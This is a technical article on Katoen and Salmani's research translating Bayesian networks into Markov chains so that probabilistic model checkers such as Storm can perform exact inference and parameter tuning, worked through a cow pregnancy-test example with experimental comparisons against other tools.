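# Joost-Pieter Katoen on probabilistic inference and verification of Bayesian networks

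## Bayesian networks, model checking and the question Katoen and Salmani asked

A Bayesian network compactly describes how a set of uncertain quantities depend on one another. People use it to work out how likely one thing is after observing others, such as a disease after a test result or a printer fault after an error message. Probabilistic model checking developed separately, in the part of computer science that tries to prove systems correct. An engineer describes a system that behaves partly at random and states a requirement in a formal language, and software computes whether the system meets it. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) report twenty-five years of growth in the field's methods and applications.

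Joost-Pieter Katoen, professor of software modelling and verification at RWTH Aachen University and co-author of the textbook *Principles of Model Checking*, works in this second field. Bahare Salmani did a doctorate in his group. In *Bayesian Inference by Symbolic Model Checking*, Salmani and Katoen (2020) began by asking how far off-the-shelf model checking techniques could answer the questions people ask of Bayesian networks. They wanted to "reduce the gap" between the two areas. They used Storm, the group's own model checker, for their prototypes. Storm has been around for a decade, and in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) still present it as a fast, current tool.

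The 2020 paper appeared at QEST, a conference on the quantitative evaluation of systems, and dealt with networks whose probabilities are all known. *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks* (Salmani and Katoen, 2021) appeared at ECSQARU, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, and dealt with networks with unknown probabilities. Salmani and Katoen rewrote and extended both papers for the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) as *Automatically Finding the Right Probabilities in Bayesian Networks* (Salmani and Katoen, 2023), and reran all the experiments. *Finding an ϵ-Close Minimal Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Salmani and Katoen, 2023), which appeared the same year at the AI conference IJCAI, is about finding the smallest change to a network's probabilities that makes the network satisfy a constraint. Salmani, whose full surname is Salmani Barzoki, completed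 the dissertation, *Probabilistic model checking and parameter tuning for Bayesian networks*, on 11 October 2024, and RWTH Aachen put it online the following year (Salmani Barzoki, 2025).

Katoen came to this from program correctness rather than machine learning. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Joost-Pieter Katoen* (Katoen and Steffen, 2025), he says he is not an AI expert, but that "formal verification methods can be used to analyze AI systems". He has in mind components of robots, cars and satellites that must not behave in unexpected and dangerous ways. His example is a robot that has to find the exit of a labyrinth using minimal energy and without hitting other robots. He would also like the output of a neural network to come with a certificate that anyone can easily check, and he favours regulation to protect human safety. Bayesian networks do not come up in the interview.

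The project that paid for this work, funded by the European Research Council from 2018 to 2024, studied probabilistic programs, which make random choices and take real-world observations into account. Bayesian networks correspond to a simple kind of probabilistic program. According to the project's page, RWTH Aachen University's *FRAPPANT*, researchers can often answer questions about such programs only with statistical evidence, and "Hard guarantees are called for."

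### Tables, evidence and inference

A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph with one table per node. Each node stands for a random variable with finitely many values. An arrow from one variable to another makes the first a parent of the second, and "acyclic" means that no path of arrows leads back to its start. A variable's conditional probability table, or CPT, has one row for each combination of its parents' values. Each row is a probability distribution over the variable's own values, so its entries add up to 1.

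Salmani and Katoen adapted the JAIR paper's running example from a 2009 book by Adnan Darwiche. In it, a cow is pregnant with probability 0.87, and the farmer has a urine test and a blood test. In the network, an arrow runs from Pregnancy to each test.

| Test | Cow pregnant? | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urine | no | 0.893 | 0.107 |
| Urine | yes | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Blood | no | 0.893 | 0.107 |
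| Blood | yes | 0.27 | 0.73 |

These tables fix the probability of every complete state of affairs. For variables v₁ to vₘ with values d₁ to dₘ, the joint probability is a product with one factor from each table:

Pr(v₁ = d₁, …, vₘ = dₘ) = Π Pr(vᵢ = dᵢ | the values of vᵢ's parents)

The probability that a cow is pregnant and both tests are negative is therefore 0.87 · 0.36 · 0.27 = 0.084564. We can multiply these numbers because no arrow connects the two tests, which means that once we know whether the cow is pregnant, one result gives no further information about the other. This is an assumption about the real cows and tests. If both tests tended to miss very early pregnancies, the network would need another variable or arrow.

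The tables save only a little space here, since they hold five independent numbers and a full list of the eight combinations would need seven. With thirty yes/no variables, the full list would have more than a billion entries, but the tables would stay small as long as each variable had few parents.

Inference is the main thing people do with a network. The evidence E = e is what they have observed, the hypothesis H = h is what they want to know about, and the task is to compute

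Pr(H = h | E = e) = Pr(H = h and E = e) / Pr(E = e)

which makes sense only if the evidence has a probability above zero. Suppose both tests come back negative. A cow that is not pregnant produces this evidence with probability 0.13 · 0.893 · 0.893 = 0.103668, so the evidence as a whole has probability 0.084564 + 0.103668 = 0.188232. The probability that the cow is pregnant all the same is 0.084564 / 0.188232, or about 0.449. Two negative tests have only brought it down from 0.87 to a little under a half, because both tests miss many pregnancies and most of the herd was pregnant to begin with.

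### Why inference is hard

The cow example required only two products and a division. A larger network has many variables that neither the evidence nor the hypothesis fixes, and the direct method adds up one product for every combination of their values. Each additional yes/no variable doubles the number of combinations.

Cleverer algorithms avoid much of this work, but they have limited worst-case guarantees. Threshold inference, the yes/no version of the task, is to decide whether Pr(H = h | E = e) exceeds a given number p. This problem is PP-complete. PP, for "probabilistic polynomial time", is the class of yes/no questions that a fast randomised algorithm answers correctly with a probability above one half. The margin above one half may be so small that finding the right answer reliably would take an astronomical number of repetitions, so a problem in PP need not have a practical algorithm.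 The class includes all of NP, and with it the classic hard problems of scheduling and routing. "Complete" means that every other problem in PP can be translated efficiently into threshold inference, so an algorithm that was fast on all Bayesian networks would give fast algorithms for all of those problems too.

This is a statement about the worst case. Salmani Barzoki points out that efficient algorithms exist for networks with certain shapes, such as those of bounded tree-width, whose graphs are close to a tree in a precise sense. No method, including model checking, can remove the difficulty in general, but a new method can work better on particular kinds of network.

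### Sampling, and how long it takes

The usual alternative to exact inference is sampling, and its simplest form is rejection sampling. A program draws a value for each variable, parents before children, using the probabilities in the tables. It keeps the sample if it agrees with the evidence; otherwise it discards the sample and starts again. The share of kept samples in which the hypothesis holds is an estimate of the hypothesis's probability given the evidence.

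Each attempt produces a usable sample with probability Pr(E = e), so a usable sample takes 1/Pr(E = e) attempts on average. For the cow with two negative tests, this is 1/0.188232, or about 5.3, which is manageable. Evidence with a probability of one in a billion takes a billion attempts per usable sample on average, and the output contains no advance warning of this.

Katoen has raised the same worry about simulation in general. He holds that one does not know when to stop simulating and that simulation cannot guarantee correct operation under extreme conditions, according to *making uncertain software predictable*, a University of Twente news item on his research grant. For sampling from Bayesian networks, at least, he and three colleagues found a way to compute the waiting time in advance. In *How long, O Bayesian network, will I sample thee?* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2018), they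 turned the network into a small program and analysed that program without running it.

The translation turns each variable into a block of code in which if-statements pick out the right row of the table and a random assignment draws a value from that row. The blocks run in sequence, parents before children. A loop repeats the whole sequence until the observed variables have their observed values. The authors proved that when the loop ends, the program's variables follow exactly the conditional distribution that inference is meant to compute.

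To find the probability that a pass satisfies the evidence, their analysis starts with the condition at the end of the pass and moves it back through the code one statement at a time. A random assignment becomes a weighted average over its possible values, and an if-statement becomes a case distinction. A parallel set of rules adds up running time, counting one unit for each random assignment and each test of a condition.

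Loops normally spoil this kind of calculation, because someone has to supply an extra fact, an invariant, that stays true from one round to the next. Here nobody has to. Every pass draws all its variables anew, so no information leaks from one pass to the next and every pass has the same probability q of failing. The infinite series 1 + q + q² + … then collapses to 1/(1 − q), and since 1 − q is the probability of the evidence, the result is a closed formula:

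expected time = (1 + expected time of one pass) / Pr(E = e)

On the cow network, each pass through the loop takes six steps: three random assignments, two checks of whether the cow is pregnant, and the test at the end of the loop. Dividing six by 0.188232 gives about 32 steps per usable sample.

Batz and colleagues tested a prototype on networks from a public repository, most of them from real applications, with randomly chosen observations. In a network for troubleshooting printers under Windows 95, a sample takes 118 steps without observations, 2,284 with one, about 430,000 with three, and 1.11 · 10¹⁵ with seventeen. They measured sampling code for this network at 9.7 million steps per second, and at that speed a single usable sample with seventeen observations would take 3.6 years. In another case, with thirteen observations, the prototype took 0.32 seconds to compute an expected wait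 of about 4.3 million years. Variable elimination, a standard exact method, handled inference there almost instantly. The largest network, a 1,041-node expert system for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, reached 1.15 · 10¹⁸ steps with ten observations.

Because the observations were chosen at random, these figures are probably worse than they would be in everyday use, where the evidence tends to be less improbable. A deeper limitation is that the formula contains Pr(E = e), which requires exact inference to compute, so in the worst case the forecast is as hard as the problem that sampling was meant to avoid. The prototype ran out of memory on several networks, in one case with a single observation. When it does finish, though, it provides information that a sampler cannot, including whether the wait is infinite because the evidence is impossible.

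### Markov chains and reachability

The repeat-until loop can also be read as a Markov chain, the kind of model that probabilistic model checkers handle best. A Markov chain is a set of states, one of them initial, with fixed probabilities of moving between states that depend only on the current state. We can model the cow example with seven states. From the start s₀, the chain moves to s₁ (not pregnant) or s₂ (pregnant). A negative urine test moves it from s₁ to s₃ or from s₂ to s₄. A negative blood test then moves it from s₃ to s₅ or from s₄ to s₆, and it stays in whichever of these final states it reaches. Any positive test contradicts the evidence and sends the chain back to s₀.

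The central quantity in model checking is the reachability probability: the probability that a run of the chain ever enters a given set G of target states. Write x(s) for this probability from state s. It is 1 if s is in G, and 0 if no path from s leads to G. For every other state it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by the probabilities of moving there:

x(s) = Σ P(s, t) · x(t), summed over all states t

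This is a system of linear equations with one unknown per state, and it has exactly one solution. With s₆, "pregnant and both tests negative", as the target, the equations are:

- x₀ = 0.13·x₁ + 0.87·x₂
- x₁ = 0.893·x₃ + 0.107·x₀
- x₂ = 0.36·x₄ + 0.64·x₀
- x₃ = 0.893·x₅ + 0.107·x₀
- x₄ = 0.27·x₆ + 0.73·x₀
- x₅ = 0 and x₆ = 1

Substituting from the bottom up gives x₀ = 0.084564 + 0.811768·x₀, where 0.811768 is the probability that at least one test comes out positive and the chain starts over. Hence x₀ = 0.084564 / 0.188232, which is again 0.449. Salmani and Katoen print the solution as 0.4925323, apparently a typo that dropped a digit from the correct value, 0.44925323. The general formula they derive for the same network agrees with 0.449.

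A probabilistic model checker automates this procedure. The user supplies the chain and a property in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens during a run, such as "the probability of ever reaching s₆ is at most 1/5". The tool sets up the equations, solves them and reports whether the property holds. In this example the property fails with either the misprinted value or the correct one. The calculation covers all runs of the chain, however often they start over, without sampling. Here it also answers an inference query. Salmani and Katoen's first result was that every Bayesian network can be translated into a Markov chain on which this works.

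## Exact inference by translating a network into a Markov chain

The seven-state chain for the cow with two negative tests works only for questions about that evidence. In 2020 Salmani and Katoen began with a more general translation, which turns a network into a single chain that can be used for every question about the network.

### One variable per step

The translation first lists the variables so that parents come before their children, which is always possible because the graph has no cycles. The chain starts in a state where no variable has a value. Each step gives the next variable on the list a value, using the probabilities in that variable's table. Its parents already have values, so exactly one row of the table applies. Once every variable has a value, the chain stays in that state.

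Each complete assignment of values to the network's variables corresponds to exactly one path through the chain, and the product of the probabilities along that path is the assignment's joint probability in the network. To compute Pr(H | E), a model checker divides the probability of reaching a state where both the hypothesis H and the evidence E hold by the probability of reaching a state where E holds.

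The drawback is size. The chain is a tree that branches at every variable. If Dₖ is the set of values of the k-th variable on the list and there are n variables, then

number of states ≤ 1 + Σᵢ Πₖ≤ᵢ |Dₖ|, with i running from 1 to n

For three yes/no variables, as in the cow network, the bound is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 states. A zero in a probability table cuts off a whole branch, so some chains stay below the bound. The chain for asia, a textbook network with eight yes/no variables, has 278 states out of a possible 511. Zeros do not help much with andes, a network of 223 yes/no variables whose tree has about 10⁶⁷ states.

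### Dropping values that no longer matter

In the 2021 version, Salmani and Katoen keep a variable's value only while at least one of its children has no value yet. In the cow network, the states for the urine test still record whether the cow is pregnant, because the blood test depends on it. The urine result has no children, so it is dropped at the next step, along with the pregnancy value. Only the blood result remains at the end, and the chain has 1 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 9 states.

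The reduction can be far greater for larger networks. If thirty yes/no variables form a single line, each the parent of the next, the tree has over two billion states and the new chain has 61. The reduction depends on the order of the variables and on how many of them have unprocessed children at the same time. For win95pts, a printer-troubleshooting network, Salmani and Katoen later worked with a chain of 9,947 states, compared with about 10¹⁹ in the tree.

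There is a price, which is that a state no longer shows everything that happened before it. The final state "blood test negative" does not record whether the cow is pregnant, so we cannot ask for the probability of reaching a state where both are true. We can ask for the probability that a run never enters a state that contradicts them:

Pr(H | E) = (1 − Pr(reach a state contradicting H or E)) / (1 − Pr(reach a state contradicting E))

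This works because each variable gets its value in some state of every path. The proof pairs each path of the small chain with a path of the tree that has the same probability at every step. In the cow example, a run contradicts "pregnant, both tests negative" with probability 0.915436 and contradicts the two negative tests alone with probability 0.811768. The equation gives 0.084564 / 0.188232, or 0.449, as before.

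The proof covers hypotheses and evidence that are lists of conditions on single variables. Salmani and Katoen state the result for any logical formula, but it does not hold for all of them. For example, with no evidence, the probability that the two tests agree is about 0.596. But no state of the nine-state chain records both test results, so no state contradicts the hypothesis that they agree, and the equation gives 1. Keeping the urine result for one more step is a simple fix, but someone has to notice that the query needs it. The 2020 tree does not have this problem.

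### Restarting when the evidence fails

Inference on the evidence-tailored chain requires computing only one reachability probability. Salmani and Katoen build this chain from the smaller one by keeping the value of every variable outside the evidence until the last evidence variable has its value, and by redirecting every transition that contradicts the evidence back to the start. For two negative tests, the result is the seven-state chain, which restarts as rejection sampling does. The idea comes from a 2014 method by Christel Baier and colleagues for conditional probabilities in Markov models.

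The general formula subtracts the probability that the hypothesis is false from 1. In the cow chain, "false" means ending in s₅, where the cow is not pregnant and both tests are negative. Solving the chain with s₅ as the target gives about 0.551, so the probability of pregnancy is again 0.449. The solution divides by one minus the probability of a restart. That difference equals the probability of the evidence, so the restarts account for the division in the definition of conditional probability.

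The chain's states must record the pregnancy until the last test, because the target states have to come after the last possible restart. Computing the probability of ever entering "pregnant" would give the wrong answer, about 0.894, because it would include runs that enter "pregnant" and then go back to the start after a positive test.

Restarts also add loops to a chain that had none. This matters little for an ordinary Markov chain, where one can always compute the two probabilities separately and divide. It matters more for Markov decision processes, which leave some choices open instead of giving them probabilities. These can describe a Bayesian network whose table entries are known only to within intervals. Finding the highest possible conditional probability then requires optimizing the numerator and denominator together, and the loops make the usual iterative solvers work poorly.

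Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, avoid the loops by asking whether the conditional probability exceeds a threshold λ. It does exactly when

Pr(H and E) − λ·Pr(E) > 0

For the cow and a threshold of 1/5, the left side is 0.084564 − 0.2 · 0.188232, or about 0.047, so the probability is above 1/5. In a decision process, the method maximises the left side over all open choices. This takes linear time if the original model has no loops. Repeating the test with different thresholds narrows the range that contains the exact value. On benchmarks that include Bayesian networks, Češka and colleagues report speed-ups of up to several orders of magnitude over the restart method.

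### Compressing what remains

Model checkers have long had to handle chains too large to write out in full. One remedy is the multi-terminal binary decision diagram (MTBDD), which stores a function of yes/no variables as a graph. To look up a number, the software starts at the top, follows one of two edges at each node according to the variable's value, and ends at a leaf that holds the number. The graph is a decision tree in which the software has merged identical parts and removed nodes that don't affect the result.

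In the cow network, much of the merging happens at the leaves. The probability that a cow is not pregnant and has one positive and one negative test is the same, 0.13 · 0.893 · 0.107, whichever test is positive, so the two cases share a leaf. Storm gets more sharing by storing the chain's transition probabilities rather than these products, because numbers such as 0.893 recur in several tables. The diagram's size also depends heavily on the order of the variables, and finding the best order is NP-hard. Salmani and Katoen's prototype simply used the parents-first order.

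AI researchers developed a different diagram for the same purpose, the probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD). A PSDD has probabilities on its edges and multiplies them along the way, so it does not need a separate leaf for every product. It can also branch on a group of variables at once, and a second tree, the vtree, determines the grouping. Once the PSDD is built, computing the probability of a given set of values takes time proportional to the size of the PSDD.

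Bisimulation minimisation shrinks the chain itself by merging states that have the same probabilities of moving to each group of merged states. Suppose the only question is whether the blood test will be negative. A cow that is not pregnant gets a negative result with probability 0.893 whatever the urine test showed, so the two states for her urine result are merged. The two states for a pregnant cow's urine result are merged for the same reason, which reduces the chain from nine states to seven. The merged chain gives exactly the same probability of a negative blood test, but it cannot be used to answer questions about the urine test.

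### Tests on real networks

The 2020 experiments used networks from the public bnlearn repository on a computer with 16 GB of memory. Writing out the tree explicitly took more than an hour and a half for nearly every network beyond the smallest. MTBDDs were far more practical:

| Network | Variables | States in the tree | MTBDD nodes | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insurance | 27 | about 10¹¹ | 102,903 | 2 s |
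| alarm | 37 | about 10¹⁶ | 2,361 | 1 s |
| hepar2 | 70 | about 10⁴² | 7,675 | 17 s |
| win95pts | 76 | about 10¹⁹ | 446,752 | 11 s |
| andes | 223 | about 10⁶⁷ | 339,485 | 180 s |
| pathfinder | 135 | about 10²⁴² | out of memory | – |

The number of states predicts the size of the diagram poorly. The tree for hepar2 is far larger than the one for win95pts, but its diagram is almost sixty times smaller.

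Salmani and Katoen then compared MTBDDs with PSDD software from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). These are the times in seconds for queries with one evidence variable, with the PSDDs built by the "minfill" method:

| Network | MTBDD build | MTBDD query | PSDD build | PSDD query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | 1.538 | 0.010 | 0.345 | 0.013 |
| insurance | 2.258 | 0.432 | 0.342 | 0.012 |
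| hepar2 | 17 | 0.074 | 12.205 | 0.056 |
| win95pts | 11.214 | 2.409 | 0.047 | 0.042 |
| andes | 180 | 1.165 | 4.724 | 4.863 |

They concluded that MTBDDs are competitive on small to large networks and that PSDDs do better on very large and huge ones. The table fits this only loosely. MTBDD queries were 36 times slower than PSDD queries on insurance, which the repository classifies as medium, and 57 times slower on win95pts, which it classifies as large. On andes, a very large network, MTBDD queries were about four times faster, but the MTBDD took so much longer to build that it would save time overall only after about 48 such queries. With 128 evidence variables, the PSDD was also slightly faster at queries.

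The experiments provide little evidence about the largest networks. Andes is the only very large network on which both methods ran, and no huge networks were tested. The PSDD software accepts only yes/no variables, so networks with other variables had to be converted first, and the reported times exclude this conversion. Pathfinder was too hard to convert. The model-checking approach has the advantage of handling variables with many values directly.

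The position of the evidence also greatly affected query time. When the evidence variables came first in the order, no query took longer than 3.064 seconds on win95pts or 0.682 seconds on hepar2. Queries took much longer when the evidence came last, because the last variables depend on the largest number of other variables. With a great deal of evidence, query time became negligible, mostly because so many conditions tended to make the probability zero, which Storm detects quickly.

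For the JAIR paper, Salmani and Katoen tried the evidence-tailored translation with MTBDDs, after removing the parts of the network that the evidence made irrelevant. This made the diagrams up to about ten times smaller when the evidence covered a small share of the variables, but the benefit shrank as that share rose towards 30%.

Bisimulation made a bigger difference. On win95pts, Storm took 0.149 seconds to prepare the reduced chain and 0.002 seconds to compute the probability of every value of every variable, while the PSDD took 0.047 and 0.017 seconds. On andes, Storm took 0.583 seconds for the same computation and the PSDD took 3.423, but Storm needed 155 seconds of preparation and the PSDD less than 5. Storm was therefore faster for repeated questions about these two networks but slower for a single question.

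### The comparison with Ace

Ace, also from UCLA, is a stronger competitor. It compiles a network into an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications with the table entries at the bottom, and reuses the circuit for many queries. Salmani and Katoen timed both tools computing the probabilities of all single-variable hypotheses. This time Storm stored the smaller chains explicitly, without decision diagrams. On most networks, Storm took about as long as Ace or slightly less. On pathfinder, where the 2020 prototype had run out of memory, Storm finished in 0.014 seconds and Ace stopped with an error.

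Ace was faster on andes, mildew and barley, probably because their tables repeat the same numbers. Andes has 1,157 table entries but only 19 distinct values, and more than 95% of mildew's 540,150 entries are repeats. Barley has a variable with 67 possible values whose table entries are all equal. Ace stores each repeated number once and reuses it in every calculation that needs it. Repeats also often mean that some parent makes no difference in a certain situation, which Ace uses too. Salmani and Katoen's translation instead creates a separate transition for each case.

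These times exclude preprocessing and compilation for both tools. Storm took a long time to prepare andes in the other experiments, so these figures are a poor basis for choosing a tool to answer a single question about a network.

The results differed for hypotheses about several variables at once, such as "at least one of these sixteen variables has a certain value". A model checker still needs only a single reachability query for these, with more target states, and Storm's running time did not change as the hypothesis grew from one variable to sixteen. Ace accepts only single-variable hypotheses, so the network needed an extra variable to represent the whole hypothesis. That variable's table doubles in size with each yes/no variable it depends on, so Ace slowed down as the hypothesis grew.

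This comparison is somewhat unfair to Ace. Salmani and Katoen mention in a footnote that one could instead add the hypothesis to Ace's logical encoding, but they did not test this. Chaining "or" variables with two parents each would also avoid the exponential table. The experiment does show that Storm needs no such workaround.

### Inference as a tool for model checking

Inference software can also solve models written for a model checker, as Holtzen, Junges and colleagues (2021) showed in *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference*. In their example, workers at several factories decide each day whether to strike, with different probabilities at each factory. They calculated the probability that all factories are on strike at the same time within a given number of days.

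Storm and Prism, another leading model checker, could not handle more than 15 factories. Each combination of factories has its own probability of going on strike together, and an MTBDD needs a separate leaf for each distinct probability. With ten factories, the diagram had 1.9 million nodes. Yet for a single day, the answer is the product of the individual strike probabilities.

Holtzen and colleagues built Rubicon, a tool that represents each factory's choices separately. It translates the model into Dice, a programming language for probabilistic inference. Dice turns each random choice into a weighted yes/no variable and builds a logical formula that is true exactly when the choices lead to the target. It then computes the answer by adding up the weights of all assignments that make the formula true, a technique known as weighted model counting. For n factories this involves 4n distinct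 probabilities instead of 2ⁿ. Rubicon compiled a 15-factory model in about 40 seconds and could then quickly recompute the answer for other strike probabilities, while Storm reached the half-hour time limit.

Rubicon did worse than Storm on several standard benchmarks. It also handles only a limited number of steps, because a chain with loops has infinitely many paths. This limit does not prevent it from handling the loop-free translations of Bayesian networks, but it cannot handle the restart chain directly.

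Newer work combines the two approaches in one tool. Gürtler and Kaminski (2026), in *noDice*, extend Dice to programs with nondeterministic as well as random choices. They compile a program into a decision diagram, turn the diagram into a small Markov decision process, and pass it to Storm, which applies the threshold method of Češka and colleagues. In their example, a plane is landing while a vehicle crosses the runway at unpredictable speeds. Given three readings from an imperfect sensor, the tool calculates that the probability of the vehicle still being on the runway is at most about 3.6%, whatever its speeds. On some benchmarks, noDice outperforms the best model checkers.

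Exact methods remain useful alongside learned approximations. *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026) compares several inference libraries on eight discrete bnlearn networks with up to 1,041 variables. An engine based on exact variable elimination had the lowest error on five of them, including the two largest, and a neural approximation had up to four times the error of exact inference. The paper recommends the exact engine whenever the network's tree-width allows it. Beyond that point, compilation can fail. In the experiments of *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), building exact sentential decision diagrams, the logical skeletons of PSDDs, became infeasible on the harder problems, and only approximate versions scaled further.

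## Networks with unknown probabilities

All the methods so far need a number for every table entry. Often nobody knows these numbers exactly, or someone wants to choose them, as a farmer does when looking for better pregnancy tests. In a parametric Bayesian network, some table entries are unknowns, called parameters, or polynomials in these unknowns.

In the cow network, let p be the probability that the urine test misses a pregnancy, and q the probability that the blood test does. Setting p = 0.36 and q = 0.27 gives the original network. The translations into Markov chains work as before, but they now produce a parametric Markov chain, with the same unknowns in its transition probabilities.

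The farmer could want a formula that gives the answer for any p and q, a single pair of values that meets a requirement, or a map of all the pairs that meet it. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

### Sensitivity functions

The formula is called the sensitivity function. For a cow with two negative tests, the calculation from the first section now gives

Pr(pregnant | both tests negative) = 0.87pq / (0.87pq + 0.103668)

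Suppose the farmer wants this probability to be at most 1/5. Multiplying out gives 4 · 0.87pq ≤ 0.103668, so pq must be at most 0.0298. The present tests have pq = 0.0972, more than three times the limit. If the farmer keeps the blood test, a new urine test can miss at most about 11% of pregnancies. In the JAIR paper, Salmani and Katoen give the limit as 0.027, which does not follow from their formula.

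Software can compute such functions by state elimination, which removes states from the chain one at a time without changing the probability of reaching the target. To remove a state, it connects each predecessor directly to each successor and multiplies the two probabilities along the way. If a state has a loop back to itself with probability r, the software deletes the loop and divides the state's other transition probabilities by 1 − r. On the seven-state chain for two negative tests, the steps are:

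- Remove s₄. State s₂ now moves to the target s₆ with probability pq and back to s₀ with probability 1 − pq.
- Remove s₃. State s₁ now moves to s₅ with probability 0.893² = 0.797449 and otherwise back to s₀.
- Remove s₁ and s₂. State s₀ now moves to s₆ with probability 0.87pq, to s₅ with probability 0.103668, and otherwise to itself.
- Delete the loop at s₀ by dividing by 0.87pq + 0.103668. The transition from s₀ to s₆ is now the sensitivity function.

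The order of removal does not affect the answer, but it strongly affects how long the computation takes.

### Where the unknowns may appear

Earlier software for parametric networks restricted the unknown probabilities. Salmani and Katoen's software combines Storm with Prophesy, a tool for finding parameter values in Markov models. They compared it with SamIam, from the UCLA group that built Ace, and with Bayesserver, a commercial product.

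| Tool | Sensitivity functions | Finding values that meet a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| SamIam | not available | any number of parameters, all in one table, each in one row |
| Bayesserver | one or two parameters, in at most two tables, each in one row | one parameter, in one row |
| Storm and Prophesy | any number, anywhere | any number, anywhere |

The limit of one row per parameter rules out some simple questions. If the farmer gives each cow the same urine test twice, p appears in the tables of both tests, and any change must affect both. Neither SamIam nor Bayesserver can handle this. With two urine tests and a blood test, all negative, the farmer's requirement becomes p²q ≤ 0.0266. This rounds to 0.027, so the misprint may come from this version of the example. (The calculation assumes that the two urine tests err independently on the same cow, which is optimistic.)

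### How large the formulas get

To see how far sensitivity functions scale, Salmani and Katoen took networks from the bnlearn repository and made more and more table entries unknown, starting near the query. When an entry changed, the other entries in its row kept their proportions to one another. These are the largest cases they report for each network:

| Network | Parameters | Time | States in the chain | Degree of the function | Terms in the function |
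|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| child | 60 | 269 s | 587 | 13 | 6,529,728 |
| alarm | 85 | 201 s | 1,118 | 10 | 651,937 |
| hepar2 | 135 | 173 s | 11,698 | 12 | 3,855,904 |
| insurance | 140 | 83 s | 22,740 | 7 | 2,780,076 |
| win95pts | 200 | 437 s | 9,947 | 16 | 7,529,772 |
| water | 255 | 247 s | 37,569 | 9 | 273,011 |
| hailfinder | 380 | 33 s | 20,304 | 3 | 9,943 |

The degree of the function is a much better predictor of computation time than the number of parameters. Hailfinder had the most parameters but took the least time. The degree depends on how many of the tables with parameters are used together, because each can contribute another factor to a product. Hailfinder's 380 parameters were in only three tables, while win95pts had parameters in 22. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

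Bayesserver can also handle problems with one or two parameters, but Storm solved most of them faster, by up to a factor of ten. A formula with seven million terms is too long for a person to read, but a computer can evaluate it for many parameter values without repeating the inference.

Someone who only wants to know which table entries matter most does not need the formula. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2023), in *The YODO algorithm*, run exact inference once and then work backwards through the calculation, much as in training a neural network. One backward pass gives the derivative of the answer with respect to every entry. They applied this to networks with up to 100,000 parameters.

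For the cow with two negative tests, the derivatives are about 0.69 for p and 0.92 for q, so a small improvement in the blood test helps more than an equal one in the urine test. Derivatives are less reliable for large changes. Extrapolating linearly from the slope for p, the urine test would need a slightly negative error rate to reach 1/5, but under the full formula an error rate of 0.11 is enough.

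Changing one entry at a time can also miss interactions. In the cow network, p matters less when q is small, because the answer depends on their product. In *Global sensitivity analysis of uncertain parameters in Bayesian networks*, Leonelli and Ballester-Ripoll (2025) treat many parameters as uncertain at once. They add a variable to the network for each uncertain parameter and compute Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the answer each parameter accounts for. These indices sometimes differed significantly from the one-at-a-time measures. Both methods help an analyst decide which entries to estimate from better data.

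### Finding one set of values

The feasibility problem is to find a single set of parameter values that meets a constraint. This is easy for the cow network, where setting p = q = 0.1 lowers the probability of pregnancy to about 0.08. For networks with hundreds of parameters, Salmani and Katoen used three search methods.

Particle swarm optimisation keeps a group of candidate points and moves them towards the best points found so far. A model checker evaluates each candidate. The method ignores the structure of the chain, so it may need very many evaluations.

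Convex programming uses the chain's equations. These contain products of two unknowns, such as p · x₄, where x₄ is the probability of reaching the target from s₄. The method starts from a guess, replaces the products with simpler expressions that are accurate near that guess, and solves the simplified problem. A model checker tests the resulting values, and if they fail, the method starts again from a new guess.

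Gradient descent computes how the reachability probability changes with each parameter, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that helps. Salmani and Katoen used Adam, a version that adjusts the step size for each parameter and is popular in machine learning.

We can check the values any method proposes by putting them into the network and running ordinary inference. But particle swarms and gradient descent can miss a solution, so their failure does not prove that none exists. Salmani and Katoen write that the convex method can also detect that there is no solution. However, *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025), which Katoen co-wrote, lists both convex programming and gradient descent as incomplete approaches.

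A complete method would have to solve the feasibility problem for parametric Markov chains, which is ETR-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in ETR (the existential theory of the reals), the class of problems that can be reduced to deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. ETR lies between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Exact solvers exist, but in practice they work for only a handful of parameters.

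The incomplete methods can handle many more parameters. In 2021, Salmani and Katoen reported feasibility runs with up to 853 parameters, on the hailfinder network. For the JAIR paper they compared the methods on harder constraints. They used gradient descent to find the lowest probability it could reach, then set the threshold 10% above that. With a 15-minute limit, particle swarms ran out of time in 34 cases and convex programming in five. Gradient descent solved all but one instance within about 200 seconds, and was often ten to a hundred times faster than the other methods.

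This design favours gradient descent, which had already found a solution to every problem in the test. It also leaves out problems with no solution.

Salmani and Katoen conclude that convex programming is better above 200 parameters. The better of its two versions was faster on five of the seven instances of that size, but mostly by a few seconds. Its clearest win was on hailfinder with 853 parameters, where it took 83.8 seconds against 185.8. Three of the five wins took zero recorded iterations, which suggests that the starting guess was already good enough.

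### Mapping the whole parameter space

If a farmer can't buy a test with exactly the error rates in a single solution, a map of the parameter space shows which other rates would also be acceptable. In the cow network, the acceptable pairs lie below the curve pq = 0.0298 and make up about 13% of the square in which p and q run from 0 to 1.

To draw such a map, the software has to show that a whole region, usually a box with one interval per parameter, meets or violates the constraint. Testing points cannot settle this, because a box contains infinitely many. Parameter lifting instead computes bounds that hold for every point in the box. It works in three steps:

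1. Treat each occurrence of a parameter in the chain as a separate parameter with the same interval.
2. Keep only the two endpoints of each interval. This loses nothing further, because the answer only rises or only falls as one occurrence changes and the others stay fixed.
3. Let each state choose freely between its endpoints. This makes the chain a Markov decision process, and a model checker can compute its highest and lowest reachability probabilities.

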